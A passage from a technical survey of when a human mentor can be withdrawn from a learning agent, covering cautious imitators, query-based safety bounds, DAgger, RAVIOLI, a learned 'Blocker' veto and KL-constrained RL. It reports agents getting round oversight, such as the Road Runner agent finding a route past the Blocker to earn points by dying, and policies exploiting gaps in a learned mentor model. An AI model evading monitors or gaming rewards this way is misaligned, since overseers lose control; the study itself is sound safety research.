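θ stops falling when the mentor is withdrawn, because the mentor's answers made it fall. If θ kept falling, the factor would grow much more slowly. With θ = 1/t, for example, it would be only 10 between step 1,000 and step 10,000. Operators who extend a falling curve from the probation record past the withdrawal date will therefore be too optimistic about this fallback.

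These factors are upper limits, and a rescaling agent may do no harm at all, but the travel agency shows how it can. At step 1,000, the true model gives client 2 plenty of vegetarian options two times out of three. The imitator's lowest probabilities, once rescaled, give them exactly half the time. Client 2 is watching for the opposite pattern, in which plenty of options appear only one time in three. Each "no" doubles the evidence for that pattern and each "yes" halves it. Because the two answers are equally likely, the difference between their counts wanders up and down with no tendency to return to zero. Eventually there will have been seven more "no" answers than "yes" answers, which puts the odds at 128 to 1, and the client will quit. This happens without any new event, because the imitator's frozen caution permanently distorts its choices, even though it had almost identified the right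 probabilities by step 1,000.

### When something new happens

The two fallbacks behave very differently in a novel situation. Suppose the delivery agent comes to a level crossing with its barrier half down, and has two mentor-models left. One gives waiting a probability of 0.99 and crossing 0.01, and the other reverses these. The lowest probability for each action is 0.01, so θ is 0.98. An agent that stops when in doubt will almost certainly stop. A rescaling agent is equally likely to wait or cross. If the first model is the true one, the rescaling agent is 50 times likelier to cross than the mentor was, so it reaches the full factor allowed by the bound in a single step.

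If the two models were completely certain of different actions, the lowest probability for each action would be zero and θ would be 1. The agent would then have no nonzero probabilities to rescale, and no bound would apply to what it did next.

A long period with few queries doesn't show that the mentor can be safely withdrawn. In a reply to Holtman in the comments, Cohen wrote that queries "will become infrequent, but they will still be well-timed". He was discussing mentor-models that copy the mentor faithfully for years before they depart from the mentor's policy. These models give no reason for a query until one of them would act differently, and the disagreement then triggers a query. This works very well while someone is there to answer, but after withdrawal the missed queries will fall on the steps where they mattered.

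Imitators that consider every computable policy face this often. Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that, in any environment, there are always simple events still to come, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

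The twin argument used against the pessimistic agent shows what such an event does to the imitator. The following steps are again derived here.

1. For any simple event that hasn't happened yet, the list includes a twin of the true mentor-model that acts identically until the event and always turns left afterwards. Another twin always turns right.
2. No answer given before the event can count against either twin relative to the truth. With α = 10^-14 and a belief of 0.5 in the true model, both stay in the top set if they take no more than 45 extra bits to describe.
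3. When the event happens, each twin gives a probability of zero to everything except its own favourite action. The lowest probability is therefore zero for every action, and θ is 1.

While the mentor is present, one answer eliminates at least one of the twins. After withdrawal, the imitator gets no answers and its beliefs stop changing, so both twins stay in the top set and θ stays at 1 permanently. The pessimistic agent can recover from a compulsory step by collecting a reward, which refutes the model that predicted none, but the imitator has no comparable way to recover. Reaching a step with a sufficiently simple number also counts as an event. Even in a world where nothing else changes, the imitator therefore stops being useful at the first such step after withdrawal or, if it keeps acting, loses its guarantee.

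The travel agency avoids this only because none of the 531,441 mentor-models on its list can change its behaviour after an event. If the real mentor did so, perhaps because a client became a vegetarian, the true policy would not be on the list and the theorems would not apply.

### Who chose the action

The theorem about unlikely events and both fallbacks depend on an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment may respond to all past actions and observations, but neither it nor the mentor may respond to the record of who chose each action. Without this assumption, copying the mentor's actions would not reproduce their results. Kosoy remarked in the online discussion that a user taking an action and an AI taking it "are not physically identical events", and that something might exploit the difference.

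In the travel agency, fairness holds by construction, since the clients judge only the recommendations. A real client might also care whether a person had signed them. Even an imitator with a perfect model of the mentor's taste would then lose that client, and the bound on unlikely events would be wrong.

Operators can check part of this during probation by comparing what followed the mentor's actions with what followed the imitator's in similar situations. They can't observe how the world responds to an unassisted run longer than the longest gap between queries so far. For example, a client who leaves after 500 recommendations in a row without a human signature will look fair if the longest gap was 300. Once the mentor is withdrawn, the unassisted run continues indefinitely, so it will eventually pass any such threshold.

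A mentor can also be unfair. For example, a mentor who takes extra care to repair any damage the agent might have done will act differently after the agent turns left than after making the same turn themselves. The agent may then learn the repairs as part of the mentor's ordinary policy, or fail to learn them because they were too rare.

The hardest case to classify is a world that reacts to the mentor's withdrawal. Suppose thieves leave the delivery van alone while a human is on call and start robbing it the day the mentor leaves. If they go by the calendar, the environment is fair, because a fair environment may change with time. The guarantee then holds but has lost its value, since it means only that the van is in no more danger than it would be with the mentor driving on the same dates, when the thieves would rob the mentor too. If they go by the absence of a human, the mentor's presence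 would have kept them away, and the guarantee is false. The probation record is the same in both cases, because the robberies start only after the mentor leaves.

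## The agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The agents described so far decide when to query by comparing hypotheses about the world or the mentor. An agent can instead query whenever its situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already answered. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved guarantees for an agent that combines this rule with an ordinary learning algorithm. The agent needs no prior probabilities, so its bounds don't contain the unknown prior probability of the true hypothesis, which made BoMAI's bound hard to use.

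### Chances that multiply

At each step the agent receives an input, such as a scan of a patient's lung. It either takes an action or asks the mentor, who shows it which action to take. Each action's payoff is the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm.

The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs, so a thousand payoffs of 0.999 in a row leave only a 37% chance. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's, and they want it to fall to zero. The usual goal in learning theory is only for the average regret per step to fall to zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare.

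The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so an answer about one input has to carry over to others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs, then

| payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

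An agent facing x can borrow the mentor's answer for x′ and lose at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. Each input is described by n numbers, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. In a later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption might fail if width were the only measurement, but a better description of the scans would place the two far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description, only how far an input is from the nearest one with a relevant answer.

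### Why a few answers are not enough

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove by construction that, for any agent whose number of queries to the mentor grows sublinearly in the number of steps T, there are worlds where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows.

1. The inputs are random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval is divided into f equal sections.
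2. There are two actions, and a coin toss for each section settles which one is right there. The right action always has a payoff of 1.
3. The wrong action has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section and dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is as low as local generalization allows.
4. Since both actions are equally good at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

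The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries, so that most sections never get an answer, and much smaller than the number of steps, because the dips become shallower as f grows. With as many sections as steps and L = 1, even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about 61%. If the number of queries is sublinear in T, a suitable number of sections exists once T is large enough.

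An agent whose mentor leaves after step N makes at most N queries however long it runs, so the theorem covers it. A simpler version of the construction, derived here with 2N sections, shows how quickly the danger grows. The mentor never answers a query in at least half of the sections. There the agent is wrong half the time on average, and each error carries an average loss of L/(8N), so the risk per step is about L/(32N). With L = 1 and a probation of 1,000 steps, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 22,000 steps and is below one in a trillion after a million. If the probation is ten times as long, the agent lasts ten times as long in the world constructed for that probation.

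### A learner and a radius

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity, and for two actions they require one of the following:

- **A finite Littlestone dimension.** This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if someone corrects the learner after every step and some policy in the class is always right.
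- **A finite VC dimension.** This is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of actions. In this case the inputs must also be "smooth", which means that no small region can receive far more than its share of them.

Any finite list of policies meets both conditions, but not every class of policies does. Suppose a doctor refers every patient whose spot is wider than some limit and sends the others home. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because any rule that refers the narrower of two spots also refers the wider one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing widths closer and closer to the limit.

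The agent works like this:

1. A standard learner gives each policy a weight, using a finite approximation if the class is infinite. It draws a policy according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability, the agent queries whatever the input is. The learner then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer.
3. The agent also looks through its record for the nearest input at which the mentor took the proposed action. If it finds one within a fixed radius, it takes that action. If not, it queries and adds the answer to the record.

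The total harm is then at most L × radius × number of mistakes, where a mistake is an action that differs from the mentor's. The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the radius limits the harm from each one. Both limits are needed, because even one mistake could be fatal without the radius, and an agent with only the radius might do a little harm at every step, which would add up.

### Actions with lasting consequences

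The first paper compares the mentor and the agent on the same sequence of inputs. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues covers decision processes in which an action changes what comes next, some states can never be left, and nobody resets the agent. Regret now compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same start. A trap that the mentor would have avoided therefore counts against the agent at every later step, whereas Mentee's theorem does not penalize an agent for a trap it has already entered.

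The proof applies local generalization to the chances of reaching each next state. Borrowing an answer from a nearby state changes the chance of any outcome at the next step by at most L times the distance to that state. These changes add up over the run, so at any step the chance that the agent is in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most the total harm so far. The shortfall in reward over T steps is at most the number of mistakes plus T times the total harm, so if the total harm goes to zero as T grows, the average shortfall does too.

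The number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the radius is T^(−1/(n+1)). The next table gives approximate values with L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Planned steps | Radius | Mistakes | Total harm | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one million | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | one trillion | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 billion |
| 10 | one million | 0.28 | 2 | 0.53 | 530,000 |
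| 10 | one trillion | 0.08 | 4 | 0.28 | 280 billion |

In ten dimensions, the mentor has to handle more than half of the first million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the regret and the number of queries are "only barely sublinear" when the number of dimensions, n, is large, because the agent has to gather answers from all over the space.

### Harm falls with the plan, not with age

The total harm in the table shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, not as an agent ages. Plaut and colleagues stress that the total goes to zero as a function of "the time horizon T, not the time step t". Within a single run, if the mentor is perfectly safe, the total harm can only rise. An agent planned for a trillion steps has a smaller radius than one planned for a million, and asks about more inputs from the start.

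The horizon therefore has to be right from the start. If the operators plan for a million steps in two dimensions and then let the agent run for ten million, the radius should have been 0.0046 instead of 0.01. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know T. The agent would work in stages, each twice as long as the one before, and choose a new radius for each stage. But harm from the first stage stays in the total, so an agent that doesn't know T could make the total harm vanish only by never doing any. Plaut and colleagues show that this is hard even when the mentor simply takes one action inside some unknown interval and another outside it, because any agent with sublinear queries will almost certainly make at least one mistake over a long enough run.

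They also prove that the harm still vanishes as T grows if the mentor stops answering after √(g × T) queries, where g is an upper bound on the expected number of queries. This is because the chance that the agent ever reaches this limit is at most √(g/T). For the two-dimensional agent planned for a trillion steps, the limit is 100 billion queries, and the chance of reaching it is at most 10%. But the agent will probably never reach the limit, so the mentor has to stay on call until the last step. Neither paper covers a mentor who leaves on a fixed date, and Plaut and colleagues list learning without a mentor as future work.

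### Near a known answer

The guarantees that remain after the mentor is withdrawn can be derived from the proofs. The agent learns only from queries, so its record and the learner's weights stop changing when the mentor leaves.

The limit on the loss from a single action survives the mentor's withdrawal. If the mentor once took the proposed action on an input within the radius of the current one, the loss from taking it now is at most L times the radius. The proof uses only the recorded answer, local generalization and the fact that the mentor's policy is fixed, so the limit holds at every later step, regardless of how well the learner has learned.

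The limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds once the mentor is withdrawn, so the harm can add up. With L = 1 and a radius of 0.001, each mistake can add as much as 0.1% to the risk. After a thousand mistakes, the bound on total harm reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Multiplying the payoffs gives a slightly better figure. If the mentor's actions were perfectly safe, an agent that made a thousand mistakes of the maximum size would still have a 37% chance of survival. After five thousand, its chance would be less than 1%.

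How long this takes depends on how often the frozen learner is wrong. A thousand mistakes take about 100,000 steps if it is wrong on 1% of inputs, and about a billion steps if it is wrong on one input in a million.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

A bound on a learner's mistakes depends on someone continuing to correct them. Suppose a learner would make at most 20 mistakes if it were told the right action after every step. If the mentor instead answers on a random tenth of the steps, the learner makes about ten mistakes for each one that a query reveals. The limit on the expected number of mistakes rises to 200, or to 20,000 if the mentor answers on only one step in a thousand. When the queries stop, the learner can repeat the same mistake for as long as it runs, so there is no limit.

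Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, prove that no learner can avoid this in general. They study learners that can make at most k queries in T steps and get no other feedback. They measure regret against the single action that is best over the whole run. Ignoring constants, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is the smaller of T/√k and T²/k². With 10,000 queries, this is about 10,000 over a million steps and 100,000 over ten million. Once k is fixed, regret grows in proportion to T. Their problem is harder than the one Plaut and colleagues study, because it doesn't assume that any policy in the class is always right.

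A simple class makes uncorrected mistakes less frequent but does not stop them. In the example of the doctor who refers patients with wide spots, suppose that widths are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the agent's limit is off by 0.0005 when the doctor leaves, the agent treats one patient in 2,000 wrongly. With L = 1, each of these mistakes carries an average risk of at most 0.00025, so the overall risk is at most one in eight million per step. In the worst case, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 5.5 million steps, compared with 22,000 in the world of independent sections. If the doctor had stayed, an answer about any patient between the agent's limit and the doctor's would have brought the two limits closer together.

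Corrections could in principle come from sources other than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people become more careful after food poisoning. Their model does not include such experiences, so it gives no bound for an agent that relies on them.

### Far from any answer

When the nearest suitable answer lies outside the radius, the agent would have asked the mentor, so it needs a fallback once the mentor is withdrawn. One option is to take the learner's proposed action anyway. The resulting loss is at most L times the distance to the nearest input at which the mentor took that action. If the mentor never took it, there is no bound.

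A better option is to copy the mentor's action from the nearest recorded input of any kind. The loss is at most L times the distance to that input. With L = 1, the bound is 1% at a distance of 0.01 but 20% at a distance of 0.2. At distances of 1/L or more, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. The agent can also stop, if stopping is safe everywhere it might need to.

To stop in time, the agent must recognise that an input is unfamiliar. The theorems assume that it can measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Experiments with trained agents suggest that this assumption is a serious weakness. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of deciding when to ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin.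 Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. A late request may still save the run while a mentor is on call, but after withdrawal, an agent that stops equally late may already have done the damage.

### Covering the whole space

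If the space of inputs is bounded, a finite number of answers can put every possible input within the radius of a recorded one. About 20,000 answers are enough for a square with sides of 1 and a radius of 0.01. No input is then unfamiliar, and if the agent copies the nearest answer, its risk at any step exceeds the mentor's by at most L times the radius. In an unbounded space, the agent can always reach unfamiliar inputs, however many answers it has recorded.

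Even a complete cover gives a guarantee only for a limited time, because the bound on harm over H steps, H × L × radius, grows with H. To keep harm to 1% or less for 1,000 steps with L = 1, the radius must be at most 0.00001. When a single number between 0 and 1 describes each input, a cover with that radius takes 50,000 answers from the mentor, so operators would do better to keep the mentor for those 1,000 steps.

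The cover is worthwhile if the mentor's policy is also simple. The doctor's action changes at only one width, so an agent that copies the nearest answer can be wrong only close to that width. With 5,000 evenly spaced answers, it is wrong on at most one patient in 10,000, and the average harm is at most 0.00005. The total harm over a million patients is then at most 0.5%, if their widths are evenly spread. If the operators can choose which scans to show the doctor, 13 answers give the same accuracy, because each can halve the range in which the doctor's action may change.

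This guarantee depends on which inputs arrive after withdrawal. If every later patient had a spot in the narrow range where the agent is wrong, each could raise the risk by as much as 0.01 percentage points, and the bound would reach 100% after 10,000 patients. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm handles inputs that cluster like this while the mentor is present. It divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. When an interval has received many inputs, the agent splits it in half and asks again. For a million steps and a single change of action, one choice of settings limits the harm to 0.4% with at most about 158,000 queries, even if an adversary picks the inputs. After withdrawal, the agent can still detect a crowded interval, but it can't get more answers from the mentor.

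Operators often can't choose the inputs and must wait for them to arrive. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) models this situation with an agent that either asks an expert or guesses on each input. Each input is an independent draw from an unknown but unchanging distribution over a cube or a sphere. Under that assumption, operators can estimate how much of the space will still be uncovered. If the agent asks once in each of M cells, when it first enters the cell, the chance that the next input after N steps falls in a new cell is at most M/(2.718 × N) on average. With 20,000 cells and a probation of a million steps, this is at most 0.74%, or up to about 7,400 unfamiliar inputs in the next million if the agent gets no more answers.

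A bounded space can still be far too large to cover. Programs that turn text into numbers usually place each text on a sphere of radius 1, often in hundreds of dimensions. If each of the mentor's answers covers inputs within a distance of 0.5, covering such a sphere in only 100 dimensions would take more than 10^30 answers. Real texts may occupy a small part of the sphere, but then the guarantee covers only texts like those seen during probation.

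In a decision process, the agent's actions also affect which inputs it receives. While it stays in covered states, its chance of reaching any particular region exceeds the mentor's by at most the harm accumulated since withdrawal. So if the mentor would have stayed in the covered region, the agent is unlikely to leave it soon. This protection weakens as the harm accumulates, and outside the region each step can add much more harm.

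The operators need to know L to set a withdrawal date from any of these figures. The agent can run without knowing L, and while the mentor is present, the harm vanishes as T grows, whatever L is. After withdrawal, the same amount of harm may occur in a tenth of the time if L is 10 instead of 1. The operators can't determine L from the probation record, because it contains the mentor's actions but none of the payoffs.

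## Replacing the mentor with a learned model of the mentor

When the mentor leaves, the learner inside Plaut and colleagues' agent gets no more corrections, and the agent loses most of its guarantee. Other designs use probation to train a policy that will act alone, so withdrawing the mentor is the last step of the method. Their weakness is that the error rate operators measure before dismissing the mentor can rise afterwards, either because the policy reaches states that were rare during probation or because an optimiser finds and exploits flaws in the learned model.

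### Labels for the learner's own states

The simplest way to replace a mentor is to record the mentor at work and train a policy to copy the recorded actions. The recordings contain only the states that a competent mentor reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there.

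Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert reaches, and each step has a cost of at most 1. Over T steps, the copy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If ε is one in 10,000 and each run lasts 1,000 steps, the copy makes a first mistake in about a tenth of its runs. That mistake may take it to unfamiliar states, where it can be wrong at every remaining step. The bound is therefore 100 per run, whereas multiplying the measured error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1.

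Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels where the learner will need them:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The current policy performs the task itself. For every state it reaches, the expert names the action an expert would take.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the next policy learns from the whole collection.
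4. After N rounds, the operators keep the policy that does best in validation runs.

If N is large enough, at least one of the policies satisfies

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner achieves on the states from all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The formula compares a run in which the policy acts alone with one in which the expert acts alone, so the guarantee still holds in full after the expert is withdrawn.

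In one test, the learner steered a kart around a track floating in space. A policy trained only to copy the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from an error. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each, or about 15,000 labels. The theorem for finite data requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is about a million even if u is 1, since T is about 1,000 steps per lap. Operators therefore can't use the theorem to decide when to withdraw the mentor and have to test the policy instead.

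### The terms of the guarantee

DAgger's advantage over plain copying depends on recovering from mistakes. When the kart falls, the game puts it back in the centre of the track, so u is small. If the kart stayed where it fell, one wrong turn at the start could spoil all 1,000 steps, in which case u would be 1,000 and the bound would be back at 100. Each run also starts afresh, and its total loss can't exceed T, so the theorem can't represent a disaster that outweighs everything else. The cautious imitator's theorems do not need resets.

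DAgger also does nothing to make probation safe. The expert labels the states the kart visits but does not stop it from falling, and the method needs some falls or near falls to learn from.

In the early rounds, the expert can take each step with probability β, which keeps a weak policy from wasting its runs. But in runs of 1,000 steps, an expert who acts 1% of the time takes part in more than 99.99% of the runs, so the results show little about how the policy does alone. Ross and colleagues' proof can use the states from these mixed runs only once β is well below 1/T, where T is the number of steps in a run. At β = 1/100,000, the expert takes no steps in about 99% of the 1,000-step runs. So a mentor's small share of the steps doesn't show that the agent can manage without one.

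The bound applies to each run separately, so harm adds up over many runs. A policy that causes an average of 0.1 extra harm per run accumulates 100 over its first thousand runs after the mentor is withdrawn. The bound also holds only if the environment and the mix of starting states stay the same. If either changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and nobody is there to label the new states.

Finally, ε has to be small, which the algorithm cannot ensure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) tested a model on two tasks, marking the positions of animals on a screen and marking those of their limbs. Plain copying achieved 0% accuracy on both, as did DAgger with 50 extra instances per task.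 In all 60 test runs, the model used up its 500 steps without placing a marker. The study attributes this to the tasks being too hard for the model rather than to unfamiliar states.

DAgger has worked better for software agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to repair real programs. A larger model, the teacher, labelled every turn and took some turns itself, though its share fell towards zero during training. The students then worked alone on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from outside the training collection, and solved 27.3% and 29.8% of them, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best rival training method achieved. These scores measure performance on new tasks, which the theorem does not cover. They are also averages over test tasks, where a failed repair does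 no harm.

### When recorded demonstrations are enough

Plain copying often does better than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that its total error can grow in proportion to T, without labels for the states the learner itself reaches. DAgger, which uses such labels, achieves the same rate when mistakes are recoverable.

In the simplest case, the expert follows a fixed rule that is on the learner's list of candidates, and the learner keeps a candidate that agrees with every recorded run. A candidate that departs from the expert in a sizeable share of runs would almost certainly have been ruled out. With a million candidates and 10,000 recorded runs, the candidate it keeps departs from the expert in at most 0.18% of new runs, with 99% confidence, however long the runs are. In all other runs the two behave identically from start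 to finish. With 1,000 steps per run and a loss of at most 1 per step, the average extra loss per run is therefore at most 1.8. The T² bound starts from an error rate per step, which doesn't reflect that the errors may all fall in a few runs.

Under these conditions, the expert can leave before the learner takes its first step. But each candidate must use the same rule throughout a run. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert can again grow with T² if the learner can choose a separate rule for every step, or if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about the candidates, consulting the expert during training gives no general improvement over copying. They expect consulting to help in practice, and think current theory is too coarse to explain why.

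### How many labels a policy needs

A learner has reason to keep asking an expert who makes mistakes. If the expert picks the right action 70% of the time, only about one 20-step demonstration in 1,250 shows the ideal path from start to finish. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues proved in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) that, with such noise, learning from recordings alone can require on the order of 2^T demonstrations for a task of T steps, or about a billion for 30 steps. A learner that can ask the expert about the states it reaches avoids this.

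DAgger queries the expert at every state, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, RAVIOLI, queries only when the answer could change which action it takes. It estimates how likely the expert is to recommend each action and calculates the margin, which is the gap between the two highest estimates. It uses all the answers so far to work out how far its estimate could be from the truth. If an error of that size could close the gap, it queries the expert; otherwise it takes the top action.

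Ignoring constants and logarithms, and supposing that all time steps are equally hard to learn, the total number of queries is at most

T² × (episodes with a low margin + learning difficulty × eluder dimension / m²)

where m is the margin below which the expert counts as unsure, and the first term in the brackets counts episodes separately for each time step. The eluder dimension is roughly the longest series of states in which each answer can still come as a surprise after all the earlier ones. Take 10 steps per episode, 1,000 candidate models for each step (which makes the learning difficulty about 6.9), an eluder dimension of 10 and an expert whose margin is always above 0.5. The formula then gives about 28,000 queries, however many episodes follow. DAgger would reach that number after 2,800 episodes. On the cartpole task, in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, RAVIOLI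 matched learners that query at every step while asking far less often.

Because of the first term, the queries continue if the expert remains unsure. If even the expert hesitates at some point in one episode out of ten, the bound keeps growing. However, only states on the expert's own ideal path count. Sekhari and colleagues consider this important because a human driver may be confident in ordinary traffic but not in the emergencies that a learner gets into. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert to be confident in those emergencies too.

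The proof by Sekhari and colleagues implies that RAVIOLI's query rule remains useful after withdrawal, although they do not discuss this. With high probability, the true model of the expert always stays within the error range the algorithm calculates, so wherever the rule doesn't trigger a query, the learner's top action is also the expert's. Without new answers, neither the estimate nor the range changes, so the rule keeps identifying such states correctly as long as the expert's true policy stays the same. The rule works like Kosoy's graduation test applied to one state at a time, and operators need a fallback only in the states that fail it.

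### A learned veto

The policies so far stop learning when the mentor leaves. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a design in which the agent goes on learning, and a classifier replaces the mentor as a permanent guard. They call the method human intervention reinforcement learning:

1. A human watches an agent learn an Atari game. When the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the human substitutes a safe action, and the agent receives a penalty.
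2. A classifier, the "Blocker", learns from the record which actions the human vetoed.
3. When the Blocker does well on frames held back from its training, the human leaves and the Blocker takes over the vetoes for good.

A human oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full game speed. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so that the overseer needed no skill at the game.

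| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result after the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | none |
| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on Level 1 | one death per 500 frames with the first Blocker, one per 10,000 with a corrected one |

No catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders before the handover either. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each of those games, and in Road Runner they died about once every 200 frames.

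The first Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1, and the Blocker stopped its usual way of doing this until the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker had learned from only 20,000 frames and apparently did not recognise the danger in such an unusual position. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers had to step back in after the handover to fix this. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

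A test on held-out frames could not have revealed the problem, because those frames came from the agent as it behaved during probation. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of dangerous action, all equally common in the test, and the classifier misses one kind. Its measured miss rate is 0.1%. If that kind earns more reward than safe play, the agent may learn to choose it at every opportunity. The classifier then misses nearly every dangerous action the agent takes, even though the classifier has not changed.

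In Pong, by contrast, the Blocker also stopped other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone, because the zone's boundary was simple enough for the classifier to learn completely. However, the Blocker could not be safely removed. In a comparison run, a human blocked the agent's catastrophes at first, and afterwards the agent was only penalized for them. It never stopped causing catastrophes, because it kept forgetting how bad they were. Even an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in a hundred.

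The amount of human time needed depends on how often the agent tries something dangerous. In Pong, the human needed 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 showed a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples, which comes to about four hours. If the agent had been careful from the start and shown one catastrophe in 100,000 frames, collecting the same examples would have taken 110 days. A well-behaved agent therefore makes it harder to train a replacement for its overseer. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that this scheme requires the human to recognise every catastrophic action, whereas their own agent's mentor only has to know a safe one.

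*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) gave more of the overseer's work to software, this time on a real robot arm. A learned scheduler hands control to the robot's own policy, to a controller that steers the arm back towards a recorded successful path, or to a program of ready-made movements. At intervals the scheduler withholds all help for a short window. If the robot makes good progress several times in a row, the next window is longer. These windows measure what the policy can do alone while help is still available, which DAgger's mixed runs do not.

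Across five tasks, including plugging in USB connectors and folding towels, the average success rate was 89.67%. The human intervention rate fell to 0.77%, compared with 14.29% for the least demanding earlier method and 54.03% for one that relied on a human operator. But the human was never withdrawn and could take over at any time, even during an unassisted window. Since one timely takeover can save a run or prevent damage, we can't tell from the 0.77% rate how many runs would have gone badly without the human.

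### Staying close to a learned mentor

Designers can limit how far an agent's whole policy departs from a learned model of the mentor, instead of vetoing single actions. This is a common way to train language models. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of each action it takes to the model's probability of the same action. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) shows that such a limit can fail even when the model is very accurate.

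Suppose the mentor never drives over a level crossing while the barrier is coming down. The learned model has no data on this situation, so it assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that the mentor always drives over and 99% to the hypothesis that the mentor always waits. This predicts the mentor very well, with an error of only 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). An agent that always drives over diverges from the model by 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100, the first time it does so. The model is then updated as if the mentor had driven over, which makes further crossings more probable under the model, so they add almost nothing to the divergence. A lifetime limit of 10 nats therefore allows this policy, even though its divergence from the real mentor is infinite.

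For a model that considers every computable policy, such opportunities keep arising, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues' proof uses twins like those that disabled the cautious imitator, except that after the event each twin pursues reward almost as well as possible. Switching to a twin's behaviour uses at most about as many bits in total as the twin's extra description. A longer probation improves the model's predictions of the mentor, but it raises the safe budget only extremely slowly, as the simplest events occur and are no longer unprecedented.

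Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice, using a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. For each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive another program rated the reply. Mixtral was also the model of a normal teacher, and the agent could depart from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

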